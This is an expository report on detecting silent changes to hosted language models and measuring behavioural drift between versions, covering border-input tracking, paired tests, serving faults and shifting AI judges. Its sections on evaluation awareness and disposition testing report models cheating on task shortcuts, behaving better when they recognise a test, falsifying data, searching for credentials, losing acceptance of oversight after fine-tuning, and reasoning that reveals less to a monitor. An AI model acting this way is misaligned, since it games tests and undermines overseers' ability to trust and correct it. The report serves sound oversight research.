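Some of the same researchers developed Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that needs only the output tokens (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are tied, or almost tied, as the model's top choice.

The reason these prompts are so sensitive is easiest to see with two tokens, A and B. The model gives each a score, and Δ is A's score minus B's. At temperature *T*, the probability of choosing A is

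*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/*T*)).

Suppose the scores are tied, so that *p* is 50%, and an update then raises A's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, *p* rises to 50.25%, and a tester would need a huge number of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, *p* jumps to more than 99.99%. The endpoint used to return A and B equally often and now almost always returns A, which a handful of samples can reveal. If A had already been ahead by 2 points, the endpoint would have returned A both before and after the update, and the tester would not have detected the change.

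Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. As the temperature approaches zero, the test's signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for almost any small change to the weights if the top tokens are tied. It falls to zero if a single token is most likely.

Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding and fluctuations in serving make many inputs behave like ties. The tester finds these inputs by sending very short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. With up to 2,000 prompts, the researchers found at least one border input on 76% of 131 commercial endpoints.

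They then sample five border inputs 50 times each as a reference, and three times each at every later check. An unchanged two-way tie gives three identical answers a quarter of the time, so a single prompt is weak evidence of a change. The test therefore averages the total variation distance over the five prompts. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. When a two-way tie becomes a single answer, it is about 0.5.

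B3IT scored 0.90 on altered versions of nine public models, on the same scale as before, where guessing scores 0.5. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about $2.20 a year. The best competing method that uses only output tokens scored 0.88 and would cost $67 a year. B3IT still scored 0.87 on models altered by a single fine-tuning step.

In a live trial, the team checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Eight endpoints met this condition. One of these changes was independently confirmed when the host, Together AI, reported in its public changelog that on 29 January it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

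B3IT also needs a temperature near zero, which customers of Anthropic and Google can no longer count on. At ordinary temperatures, border inputs lose their special sensitivity, so testers have to collect many more answers.

### Comparing hosts and interfaces

The same statistics can compare two hosts on the same day. Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced Model Equality Testing for this purpose in 2025. An auditor sends the same prompts to both hosts and collects many answers of up to 50 tokens. The test checks whether the average Hamming distance (the number of positions at which two answers' tokens differ) is larger between answers from different hosts than between answers from the same host. If the weights are public, the auditor can run a trusted copy and compare a host with it.

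Model Equality Testing scored only 0.670 in the 2025 comparison with log-probability tracking, at an estimated cost of $146 a year. The developers of a rival method ran that comparison and chose subtle changes and small samples. Substituting a smaller model is a much larger change than one step of fine-tuning.

High sensitivity can be a drawback when an auditor compares hosts, because two honest companies may run identical weights on different hardware, and a very sensitive test will detect the hardware difference. In B3IT, a prompt that was a border input on one host had 2.4 times the odds of being one on another host of the same model, compared with 1.07 times for different models. The overlap was only partial, so an auditor cannot simply use a reference from one host to test another. The auditor needs to know how much trusted copies differ across hardware before calling a difference suspicious.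 Chauvin and colleagues also describe Token-DiFR, a 2025 method for auditors who hold the weights. It compares a host's tokens with those of a trusted copy that uses the same random seed, which removes much of the ordinary variation.

The interface can affect behaviour more than the host does. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's website with the API names that OpenAI provides for testing the same models. In each condition, another AI model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 14 conversations of 20 turns, and two research assistants graded the replies. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, through the API as on the website. It referred the user to outside help about 40 times as often on the website as through the API. For GPT-5, the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction.

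The researchers assumed the weights were the same, as OpenAI's documentation implies, but could not check this. System prompts, filters and routing could explain the gap. The sample is small, and the graders agreed only moderately. Still, an auditor who tested GPT-4o through the API would have described a different system from the one most people used.

### Changed results under an unchanged name

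When a finding changes but the model's name does not, the provider may have updated the model. The cause could also be chance, a different access route or a change in the grader. Published cases differ in how many of these explanations they rule out.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and reported large changes on several tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when they repeated questions to the same version, its answers differed only 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the large changes. But the researchers knew they were comparing different versions, so the study shows how fast the models behind a product changed and is not evidence that a pinned version changed.

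Kirgis and colleagues found that in August 2025 the model behind the API name gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour, such as contradicting a delusion. In October the model behind that name showed more protective behaviour than harmful behaviour. GPT-4o's results stayed about level over the same period, with the same prompts and the same AI judge, so a change in the judge or the simulated user is unlikely to have caused the reversal.

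However, the name is an alias that, according to OpenAI's documentation, points to whatever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI pointed it to a different snapshot. Kirgis and colleagues overstate their case when they write that the version had remained the same, but their result shows how quickly a finding about an alias can become outdated.

Even a pinned snapshot may have changed without notice. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as a judge. An AI agent tried 11 approaches to a task and gradually favoured those the judge preferred. Liu measured how much practice on text tasks changed the approaches the agent later favoured on visual tasks. In May 2026 the effect averaged 1.176 over eight runs, where anything above 0.5 counted as strong. In June, with the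 same procedure and model name, it was exactly zero in all eight runs.

A difference this large is not due to chance, and Liu concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation. But the requests had gone through a proxy, an intermediary service between Liu and OpenAI. On 27 June Liu repeated the experiment through a different service, and the effect was strong again in all ten runs. If the snapshot had changed, the May result should not have come back. The proxy may have failed in June or served something other than the snapshot. Liu's formula also gives exactly zero if the agent never learns anything, for example because no usable verdicts arrive.

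Huang ruled out more alternative explanations for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic serves under an identifier with fixed weights. Huang compared 768 matched trials from June and August 2026. At the low reasoning setting, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of the June trials and none of the August trials. With reasoning switched off, the influence of the order of the answer options roughly halved, from 0.176 to 0.091. The influence of asking whether the model approved or opposed an action stayed at 0.273. The model also began to refuse two dilemmas about veterinary care it had previously answered.

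These requests went through a command-line client, so Huang checked the text the client added and found that only the date and version stamps had changed. Other Claude models gave almost the same answers when Huang repeated identical prompts weeks apart, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the changes in reasoning. The estimate for option order is less precise because it is based on 11 groups of questions, though two larger comparisons showed similar declines. Huang found no announcement of the changes and could not identify their cause.

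### Faults in the serving infrastructure

Anthropic's postmortem of the August 2025 problems with Claude is an unusual case of a provider explaining how behaviour had changed without new weights. Anthropic found three overlapping faults.

From 5 August, Anthropic's router sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, initially 0.8%, to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change to traffic distribution on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% for one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to reach the same wrong server, so some users had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing.

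On 25 August a faulty configuration on some servers occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare. A few users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the replies. At about the same time, new code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler bug that sometimes excluded the most likely token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An outside monitor could easily have missed it too. If it had sent 15 requests a day, as in the B3IT trial, and requests had been misrouted at random at the initial rate of 0.8%, about 89% of the daily checks would have contained no misrouted request. Log-probability tracking might also have missed the compiler bug, because the model computes its probabilities before the software chooses a token.

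The result would also have depended on the access route. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's platform. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public incident page, lists the problem as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the misrouting began.

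### What to do after an alarm

A statistical alarm shows which endpoint changed and roughly when, but not why. Log-probability tracking reacts in the same way to new weights, a new system prompt or new hardware. One of its 37 alarms was for a model on the host Chutes whose tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think the host probably made a superficial change to the software that converts tokens into text. The alarm was correct, but the change probably made no difference to anyone who relied on the model's judgement.

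A test can also miss a change that matters. A host could shorten answers at busy times without altering the first token, which is all these two methods examine. In Huang's comparison, a monitor that tracked only the approve-or-oppose measure would have detected no change. A provider could also deliberately hide a change.

The cheap tests are therefore most useful for deciding when to run more expensive ones, such as the auditor's 300 attempts to extract tenants' details from the city's housing chatbot.

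## Measuring whether behaviour shifted between two versions

When an alarm sounds or a provider announces a new version, overseers need to know whether the behaviour they rely on has changed, and by how much. Usually this behaviour is a disposition, a model's stable tendency to act in a certain way, such as refusing harmful requests. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University argues that testers should treat a behavioural test like a laboratory scale. Before trusting the test, they should check that it gives the same result twice for the same model and find the smallest change it can detect.

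### Preparing the test

Testers choose which behaviours to measure, starting with those that the existing approval depends on. For the city's housing chatbot, that means withholding tenants' personal details. Testers should settle the list before seeing any results, because a team that tests 20 behaviours at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm even if nothing has changed.

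Each behaviour needs many test items, each with a right answer that no reasonable reviewer would dispute. If the right answer depends on who is in charge, the system prompt should specify who that is. Details of the instructions can matter a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from simulated hacking exercises that the UK AI Security Institute ran on the model. Astra took malicious actions, such as attacks on outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, compared with 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

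Testers therefore write each question in several wordings, so that the result does not depend on one phrase. A model that fails on one wording tends to fail on the others, so six wordings are not six independent pieces of evidence. Kaplan accounts for this by randomly resampling whole questions, with all their wordings, 10,000 times and recalculating the result each time. The spread of these results gives the confidence interval. In Kaplan's data, treating the wordings as independent would have understated the variance of some comparisons by a factor of up to three.

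The next step is a null test, in which the same unchanged system answers every item twice. Any difference between the two runs is noise. After that, both versions answer the same items with the same settings, ideally on the same server. Kaplan ran one unmodified model on several server instances and got results up to about 3 points apart. Customers of a hosted model cannot choose the server, but they can alternate between the two versions over the same hours and repeat the null test on different days.

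### Comparing the answers in pairs

Suppose a test contains 400 requests that a model should refuse. The old version refuses 380 of them and the new version 368.

| | New version refuses | New version complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version refuses | 360 | 20 | 380 |
| Old version complies | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 368 | 32 | 400 |

The refusal rate fell 3 points, from 95% to 92%, but 28 answers changed, or 7% of the total. Of these, 20 became worse and 8 became better. Researchers call each of the 20 a negative flip, which is an item that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not.

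A paired comparison looks only at the 28 requests on which the versions disagree. If the update had made no difference on balance, each change would have been equally likely to go either way, so the expected split is 14 to 14. The gap between the two counts would then have a standard deviation of √28, or about 5.3. The actual gap is 12, which gives

*z* = (20 − 8) / √28 ≈ 2.3.

This exceeds 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. An exact calculation gives a probability of about 4% for a split at least this uneven.

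An unpaired test uses only the two refusal rates. The standard error of their difference is √(0.935 × 0.065 × 2/400), or about 1.74 points, where 0.935 is the average refusal rate. A fall of 3 points then gives *z* ≈ 1.7, which is not significant, although the paired analysis of the same 800 answers does support a finding.

The explanation is that both versions find the same requests difficult. Twelve requests got past both of them. If their failures had been unrelated, the expected number would have been 400 × 5% × 8%, or 1.6. In general,

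Var(new − old) = Var(new) + Var(old) − 2 Cov(new, old),

and the covariance is positive when the two versions tend to fail on the same items. The unpaired test sets it to zero, as if each version had received its own 400 requests and the new version might simply have drawn a harder set. Pairing removes that possibility and cuts the standard error to about 1.3 points. An unpaired test would need nearly 700 requests per version to be as precise.

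The paired test only detects a difference between the number of answers that became worse and the number that became better. If 14 had become worse and 14 better, *z* would be zero, even though the new version would comply with 14 requests that the old one refused. Somebody therefore has to read the negative flips. If 15 of the 20 involve fraud, that is a serious finding for a bank, regardless of how the total changed.

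The null test helps interpret these counts. If the old version changes 24 of its own 400 answers when rerun, most of the 28 changes between versions are probably ordinary variation, and the 20 negative flips are an unreliable list of what the update broke. Running each of those 20 requests ten more times on both versions would separate the requests that reliably got worse from those on which both versions give inconsistent answers.

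### Stating what the test could have missed

The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that a test would detect with a given probability, usually 80%. At the 5% significance level it is 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 to reach the threshold plus 0.84 to exceed it 80% of the time. In the refusal example this comes to about 3.7 points. The observed fall of 3 points is smaller than that, so detecting it took some luck. If the true fall is exactly 3 points, a repeat with 400 new requests would reach significance only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 600 requests. Halving the minimum detectable change takes four times as many requests.

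When a test finds no significant change, Kaplan recommends reporting a bound instead of "no change". The bound is the smallest range centred on zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. If that interval runs from −3 to +1 points, the tester can report that any change is probably within 3 points, and the reader can decide whether that is small enough.

Tracking rare behaviours requires many replies. Distinguishing a misbehaviour rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. Kaplan points out that a widely used test for broad misalignment has only eight questions. Even thousands of replies to that test are evidence only of how a version responds to those eight questions.

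Finally, testers report each behaviour separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 does this when comparing the model with Claude Opus 5. In longer conversations, the new model did better on biological weapons but worse on influence operations and on tracking and surveillance. Its election integrity results were slightly lower but within the margin of error. A single harmlessness score would have combined these changes, and a city worried about surveillance could not have seen that the results on surveillance had worsened.

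### Testing the method on known changes

Kaplan checked the method on changes of known strength, using two models with public weights. Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct cannot. There were three sets of questions:

- Self-interest: does the model decline options that would give it more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs? (30 questions in six wordings each)
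- Oversight acceptance: does the model accept being stopped or modified? (30 questions in six wordings each)
- Harmful requests: does the model refuse them? (35 requests from the public benchmark HarmBench, in one wording each)

To create the changes, Kaplan fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical questions with answers. The share of answers that were subtly harmful rather than correct ranged from 0% to 100%, while the questions and the amount of training stayed the same. Kaplan then compared each model with the one trained only on correct answers, which isolates the effect of the harmful ones.

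That baseline suits scientific work, but it is incomplete for oversight because harmless fine-tuning also changed the models. After training on correct advice alone, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests was 19 points lower than the original model's. An organisation that fine-tunes an approved model needs to know this total change as well as the share that its questionable data caused.

The null test, which compared a model with itself, worked as expected. Across 40 comparisons on self-interest, the average difference was 0.6 points and a typical gap was about 3. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of them, about as many as expected by chance. Most of the variability came from the models' own randomness, and only 2% to 16% came from the AI judge that labelled the answers. Adding questions would therefore improve precision far more than using a better judge, provided that the same judge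 scores both versions.

The smallest change the test could detect depended on how much the answers varied. On self-interest, Qwen with reasoning gave the acceptable answer about 95% of the time, and the test could detect a change of about 3 points. With reasoning off, or with Llama, the smallest detectable change was about 6.5 to 11 points. On the harmful-request set, it was 11 to 23 points. With reasoning on, Qwen's refusal rate fell from 87% to 79% after training on correct advice, and the test could not distinguish this fall from noise. Organisations that test refusals with a few dozen requests should expect the same problem.

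An overall score can miss changes in individual dispositions. An earlier pilot compared Qwen trained on harmful advice with the original model on seven dispositions, and the combined score fell by only 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. Self-interest answers had worsened by about 18 points and oversight acceptance by about 16, though the change in oversight acceptance was only borderline significant. Averaging these two with five dispositions that showed no clear change diluted both effects. Kaplan then wrote new questions for the two dispositions that had changed. In the main experiment, self-interest answers worsened by only 12 points. Effects often shrink like this when researchers follow up the largest ones from a small pilot.

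### A shift that reasoning kept out of the answers

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed to resist the harmful training until harmful examples made up 90% of the data. Kaplan then retested the same weights with reasoning off. The table gives the percentage-point change in acceptable self-interest answers compared with the model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
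|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama, which has no reasoning | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

The model had therefore learned from the harmful advice all along, as readings of its internal activations also indicated. At a harmful share of 75%, Qwen gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off. A tester who used only the default setting could have correctly reported that self-interest had changed by no more than 3 points. If the operator had then switched reasoning off to save money, the model would have been 30 points worse.

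Deception seems an unlikely explanation. If the model had been reasoning its way to a selfish choice and then hiding it, selfish reasoning should often have come before acceptable answers. That happened in only 6 of 349 cases at the 75% share, though this count is rough because the judge had been checked on answers and not on reasoning.

Kaplan considers three other explanations, which could all be partly true. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed the model's direct answers more than its answers after reasoning. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the developer's original safety training. Finally, reasoning pushes every version's score towards the top of the scale, which leaves less room for differences to show, though this alone could not hide a gap of 30 points.

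Just 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before it was finished, reduced the shift at the 75% share from 21 points to 5. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, the shift fell from 23 points to 15. So the content of the reasoning seems to matter, and having a reasoning phase at all may also help, although the filler result is uncertain. Nobody has yet run the most direct test, which is to include reasoning in the harmful training examples and see whether the shift then appears in the answers.

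The study used two small models and deliberate fine-tuning, and did not test any provider's update. Most of the harmful shares were tested with only one training run, so a repeat could put the jump somewhat above or below 90%. With reasoning on, Kaplan also compared models on different server instances and discarded replies that ran out of space, which probably hid some of the shift. All the questions were in chat format. Kaplan cites 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which extra safety training made a model look well behaved in chat while it kept misbehaving as an agent. The exact numbers may not carry over to large commercial models, but the effect is still enough reason to test every reasoning setting that a deployment uses, and to test with reasoning off where possible.

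Outside testers cannot always control how much a model reasons. OpenAI has no current plans to offer GPT-6 Astra with reasoning off. The amount of reasoning can also change without notice, as Huang found with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Testers should record how often and how long each version reasons, as well as which setting they requested.

### Predicting which answers will get worse

Retesting everything after each update is expensive, so it would help to know in advance which items are likely to become negative flips. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a signal that predicts these flips in six updates of models with public weights. Five were ordinary updates: Qwen2 to 2.5, Qwen2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 7B v0.2 to v0.3, and Gemma 1.1 to 2. They treated the sixth, the much larger step from Llama 2 to 3, separately.

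Average scores improved even though many correct answers became wrong. Qwen3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen2.5 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. Qwen2.5 probably got some of those 365 right by lucky guessing, since it answered fewer than half of the 3,000 questions correctly. Each version answered each question only once, at temperature zero, so the study cannot separate lucky guesses from lost knowledge.

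The researchers used AUC to measure how well each signal identified the flips. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen flip gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen item that stayed correct, so 0.5 is again no better than guessing. One simple signal is the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigns to its own answer, with low confidence counted as high risk. The ranges below cover the five ordinary updates.

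| Benchmark | Correct answers lost | AUC of old version's confidence | AUC of new version's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 25–29% | 0.74–0.84 | 0.82–0.85 |
| GPQA (harder multiple choice) | 29–47% | 0.65–0.75 | 0.66–0.75 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3–24% | 0.54–0.68 | 0.62–0.78 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 5–55% | 0.55–0.70 | 0.57–0.68 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10–25% | 0.44–0.64 | 0.61–0.81 |
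| MBPP (programming) | 10–14% | 0.48–0.70 | 0.62–0.81 |

Sheng and Lu also tried signals that compare the two versions. Likelihood drift, for example, measures how much more probable the new version's answer is under the new version than under the old one. These signals most often added information on programming and harder mathematics, perhaps because a model can write a program fluently and confidently and still make a mistake. Their value varied between updates. On HumanEval, likelihood drift had an AUC of 0.80 for the update from Qwen2 to 2.5 and 0.54 for the Mistral update. These figures are imprecise because that benchmark had only 10 to 17 flips per update. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one.

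The old version's confidence is the important column for anyone hoping to skip part of a retest, because it is the only one of these signals available before the new version answers. It is moderately useful for multiple-choice questions and close to guessing for much of the programming. The other signals require running the new version on every item, so they can save work only in grading. That helps when people have to read the answers, but not when a program checks them.

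In an experiment covering three cases, Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of items back to the old version. With the better signal in each case, this caught between 29% and 40% of the negative flips, compared with about 10% for a random choice. A reviewer with time to read a tenth of the answers would find more problems this way, but would still miss most of them. Sheng and Lu picked the signals after seeing the results, so a reviewer who had to choose beforehand would probably do worse.

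Reviewers also cannot use a sample of risky items to measure how far behaviour shifted overall, because it concentrates on losses and leaves out many of the gains. They need a random sample as well. The study covered only questions with right and wrong answers, on models whose internal probabilities were available. It is an open question whether anything similar works for refusals, or through a commercial API that returns only text.

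### Models that recognise tests

Many recent models can often recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, a new version that recognises more tests will get better results even if it treats real users exactly as before.

Suppose, for example, that both versions misbehave in 10% of tasks they take to be real and in 2% of tasks they take to be tests. The old version recognises 20% of the test items as tests, so its measured rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2%, or 8.4%. The new version recognises 70%, so its measured rate is 4.4%. Misbehaviour seems to have almost halved, although both versions behave the same way in each situation. Pairing does not help, because both versions already answered the same items. A null test does not reveal the problem either, because each version recognises tests consistently.

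Something like this may have happened between two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice gave both versions a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an added line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating from 57% to 53%, and Fable 5.2's from 34% to 7%. The measured improvement was therefore 23 percentage points without the line and 46 with it. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But others can copy the design quickly and easily by running both versions with and without a cue that they are in a test, and checking whether the difference between versions stays the same.

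Recognising a test does not always affect a model's behaviour. In Kaplan's experiments, behaviour shifted no more on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others. It did not shift in the condition where the model mentioned tests most often, on 75% of the questions. Kaplan also cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. These findings concern models with no evident reason to hide anything. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that has merely picked up habits specific to tests from one that uses its recognition of tests to pursue different goals in different settings. Researchers cannot tell the two apart if they observe them only during tests.

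Whether a model recognises a test is also hard to measure. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes one method, in which researchers show a model two transcripts and ask which is more likely to come from an evaluation. This measures whether the model can identify an evaluation when asked, but not whether it considers the possibility unprompted. Developers also count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, which misses suspicions it does not write down. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5's awareness of tests was significant and not always put into words.

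Current system cards report models' awareness of being tested alongside behavioural results, but seldom work out how that awareness affects the results. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures and also mentioned being tested significantly more often, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement would persist outside a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this complaint about the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal states found that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The card gives little or no estimate of how much better or worse those choices became.

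OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had both models write that turn with simulated tools. An AI monitor looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times, or 53% less often. The comparison is paired and uses realistic tasks, and the difference is well beyond chance, with *z* about 3.8 even if no task was flagged for both models. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, which the total doesn't show.

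Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model had shown such signs, and Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. Awareness expressed in the reasoning does not explain the improvement, though unexpressed awareness might. The monitor also judged behaviour from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's, so some of the drop in flags could come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

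Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36% for Sol. But Astra also mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it does not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

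## Keeping results comparable when graders and benchmarks change

Kaplan gave both versions of a model the same questions and had the same judge label the answers. Few organisations can keep the questions and the judge the same for years. The judge is often a commercial model with a retirement date, and test sets become too easy or turn out to contain errors. Testers also change the scoring rules, the tools they give the tested model and the reasoning setting. A published trend therefore reflects changes in the testing as well as changes in the tested system.

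### Separating the model from the judge

Suppose a company reports what share of its chatbot's answers pass a quality check. In spring, a judge passes 80% of them. By autumn, the company has updated the chatbot and replaced the judge, and the pass rate is 59%. To find out what caused the 21-point fall, the company has both judges score both sets of answers.

| | Old version's answers | New version's answers |
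|---|---|---|
| Old judge passes | 80% | 78% |
| New judge passes | 60% | 59% |

The old judge rates the new version 2 points lower than the old one, and the new judge rates it 1 point lower. Switching judges costs the old version 20 points and the new version 19. Averaging each pair gives

model: ½ · [(78 − 80) + (59 − 60)] = −1.5 points

judge: ½ · [(60 − 80) + (59 − 78)] = −19.5 points.

The two parts always add up to the total, even when the averages mean little. If the old judge had rated the new version 10 points higher than the old version and the new judge had rated it 10 points lower, the model's part would be zero, even though the judges disagreed about what a good answer is. Someone would then have to read the answers. The table also doesn't show whether 80% or 60% is the better estimate of the old version's quality. The company can find that out only by comparing the judges' ratings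 with people's ratings.

### Twenty models reviewing the same papers

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, November 2026) measured how much a judge can change between versions. Twenty models reviewed papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, using the official form. The form ends with a rating from 1 to 4, and Guo counted a 3 or 4 as a vote to accept.

On a first sample of 22 to 24 papers per model, Claude Opus 4.6 voted to accept 82%. The next three versions accepted 46%, 54% and 17%, and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Human reviewers voted to accept in 31% of their reviews of these papers, so neither Opus 4.6 nor Opus 5.5 was close to them. On 183 randomly drawn papers, Opus 4.6 accepted 62% and Opus 5.5 accepted 10%. Opus 5.5 rejected 95 of the papers that Opus 4.6 had accepted and accepted none that Opus 4.6 had rejected.

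Chance cannot explain the drop, because each version changed its vote on only one paper when Guo ran them again on the first sample. A lower reasoning setting also made little difference, since Opus 5.5 gave 21 of 24 papers the same rating. OpenAI's models did not show the same drop, and voted to accept between 0% and 29% of the papers in every generation.

Telling the judge what share of submissions to accept did not bring either model close to that share. Guo stated in the prompt that ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions and asked for ratings to match, but Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 still accepted 12%.

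The versions agreed much better on which papers were stronger. Guo also asked each model to place every paper on a percentile scale. On 57 further papers, the two versions' percentiles had a correlation of 0.73, although the shares of papers they accepted differed by 44 percentage points. Repeat runs of the same version on the first sample had higher correlations, 0.87 and 0.94, so the update also changed the order somewhat.

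### Swapping the critiques

A reviewer writes a critique and then turns it into a rating. To see which step had changed, Guo removed all scores and recommendations from the critiques the two Opus versions had written. Each version then rated both sets of critiques without seeing the papers. This is the same two-by-two design, with critiques in place of the chatbot's answers.

On 79 papers, the accept share in the full reviews had fallen by 51 points, which Guo divides into three parts:

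| Part | Change in accept share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | −35 points | Replacing the old version's critique with the new one's, with the same model rating both |
| Scorer | +14 points | Having the new version rate a critique instead of the old one |
| Verdict | −30 points | The change in how far a version's full review is more favourable than its rating of its own critique |

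The new version therefore wrote critiques that led to lower ratings whichever model read them. Ratings from GPT-6.1 Sol, an outside scorer, fell by the same 35 points. The drop was still 24 points after another model rewrote every critique in neutral language, so harsher wording accounts for some of it. The rewritten critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper for Opus 5.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6. In a check of 30 papers, GPT-6.1 Sol found support in the papers' text for 83% of the Opus 5.5 weaknesses and 87% of the Opus 4.6 ones, so most of the extra criticism seems to have had a basis.

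The scorer part is less reliable. On a subset of 22 papers, when the scorers could also see the paper, Opus 5.5 became the harsher of the two by 14 points. The critique part stayed large, at −36 points.

Moving the pass mark can correct for a judge that has become stricter overall, but not for one that looks for different things. Opus 4.6 commented on novelty in 18% of its reviews, while later Claude models did so in 46% to 83%. A judge of chatbot safety could change in the same way, and the pass rate alone would not show it.

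### Twelve models grading essays

A judge's strictness can change in either direction. In August 2026 Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared 12 models as graders of student essays. The main test used 977 Brazilian essays with human scores on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions:

| Update | Change in average score | Correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa |
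|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good year groups, the second group would have seemed 133 points worse. All five shifts were larger than chance would produce. Sunkavalli accessed every model through Amazon Bedrock, so changes in the serving software may have contributed to the shifts.

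Before collecting any data, Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", meaning that updates would change the graders' strictness but not their agreement with humans. Sunkavalli measured agreement with weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The prediction failed because kappa clearly changed in four of the five updates.

However, the failure depends on the measure. If a grader takes 100 points off every essay, its correlation with human scores stays the same, but its kappa usually falls. No correlation in the table moved by more than 0.03, so a school that monitored only correlation would have experienced almost exactly the silent drift Sunkavalli predicted.

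### Choosing a repair

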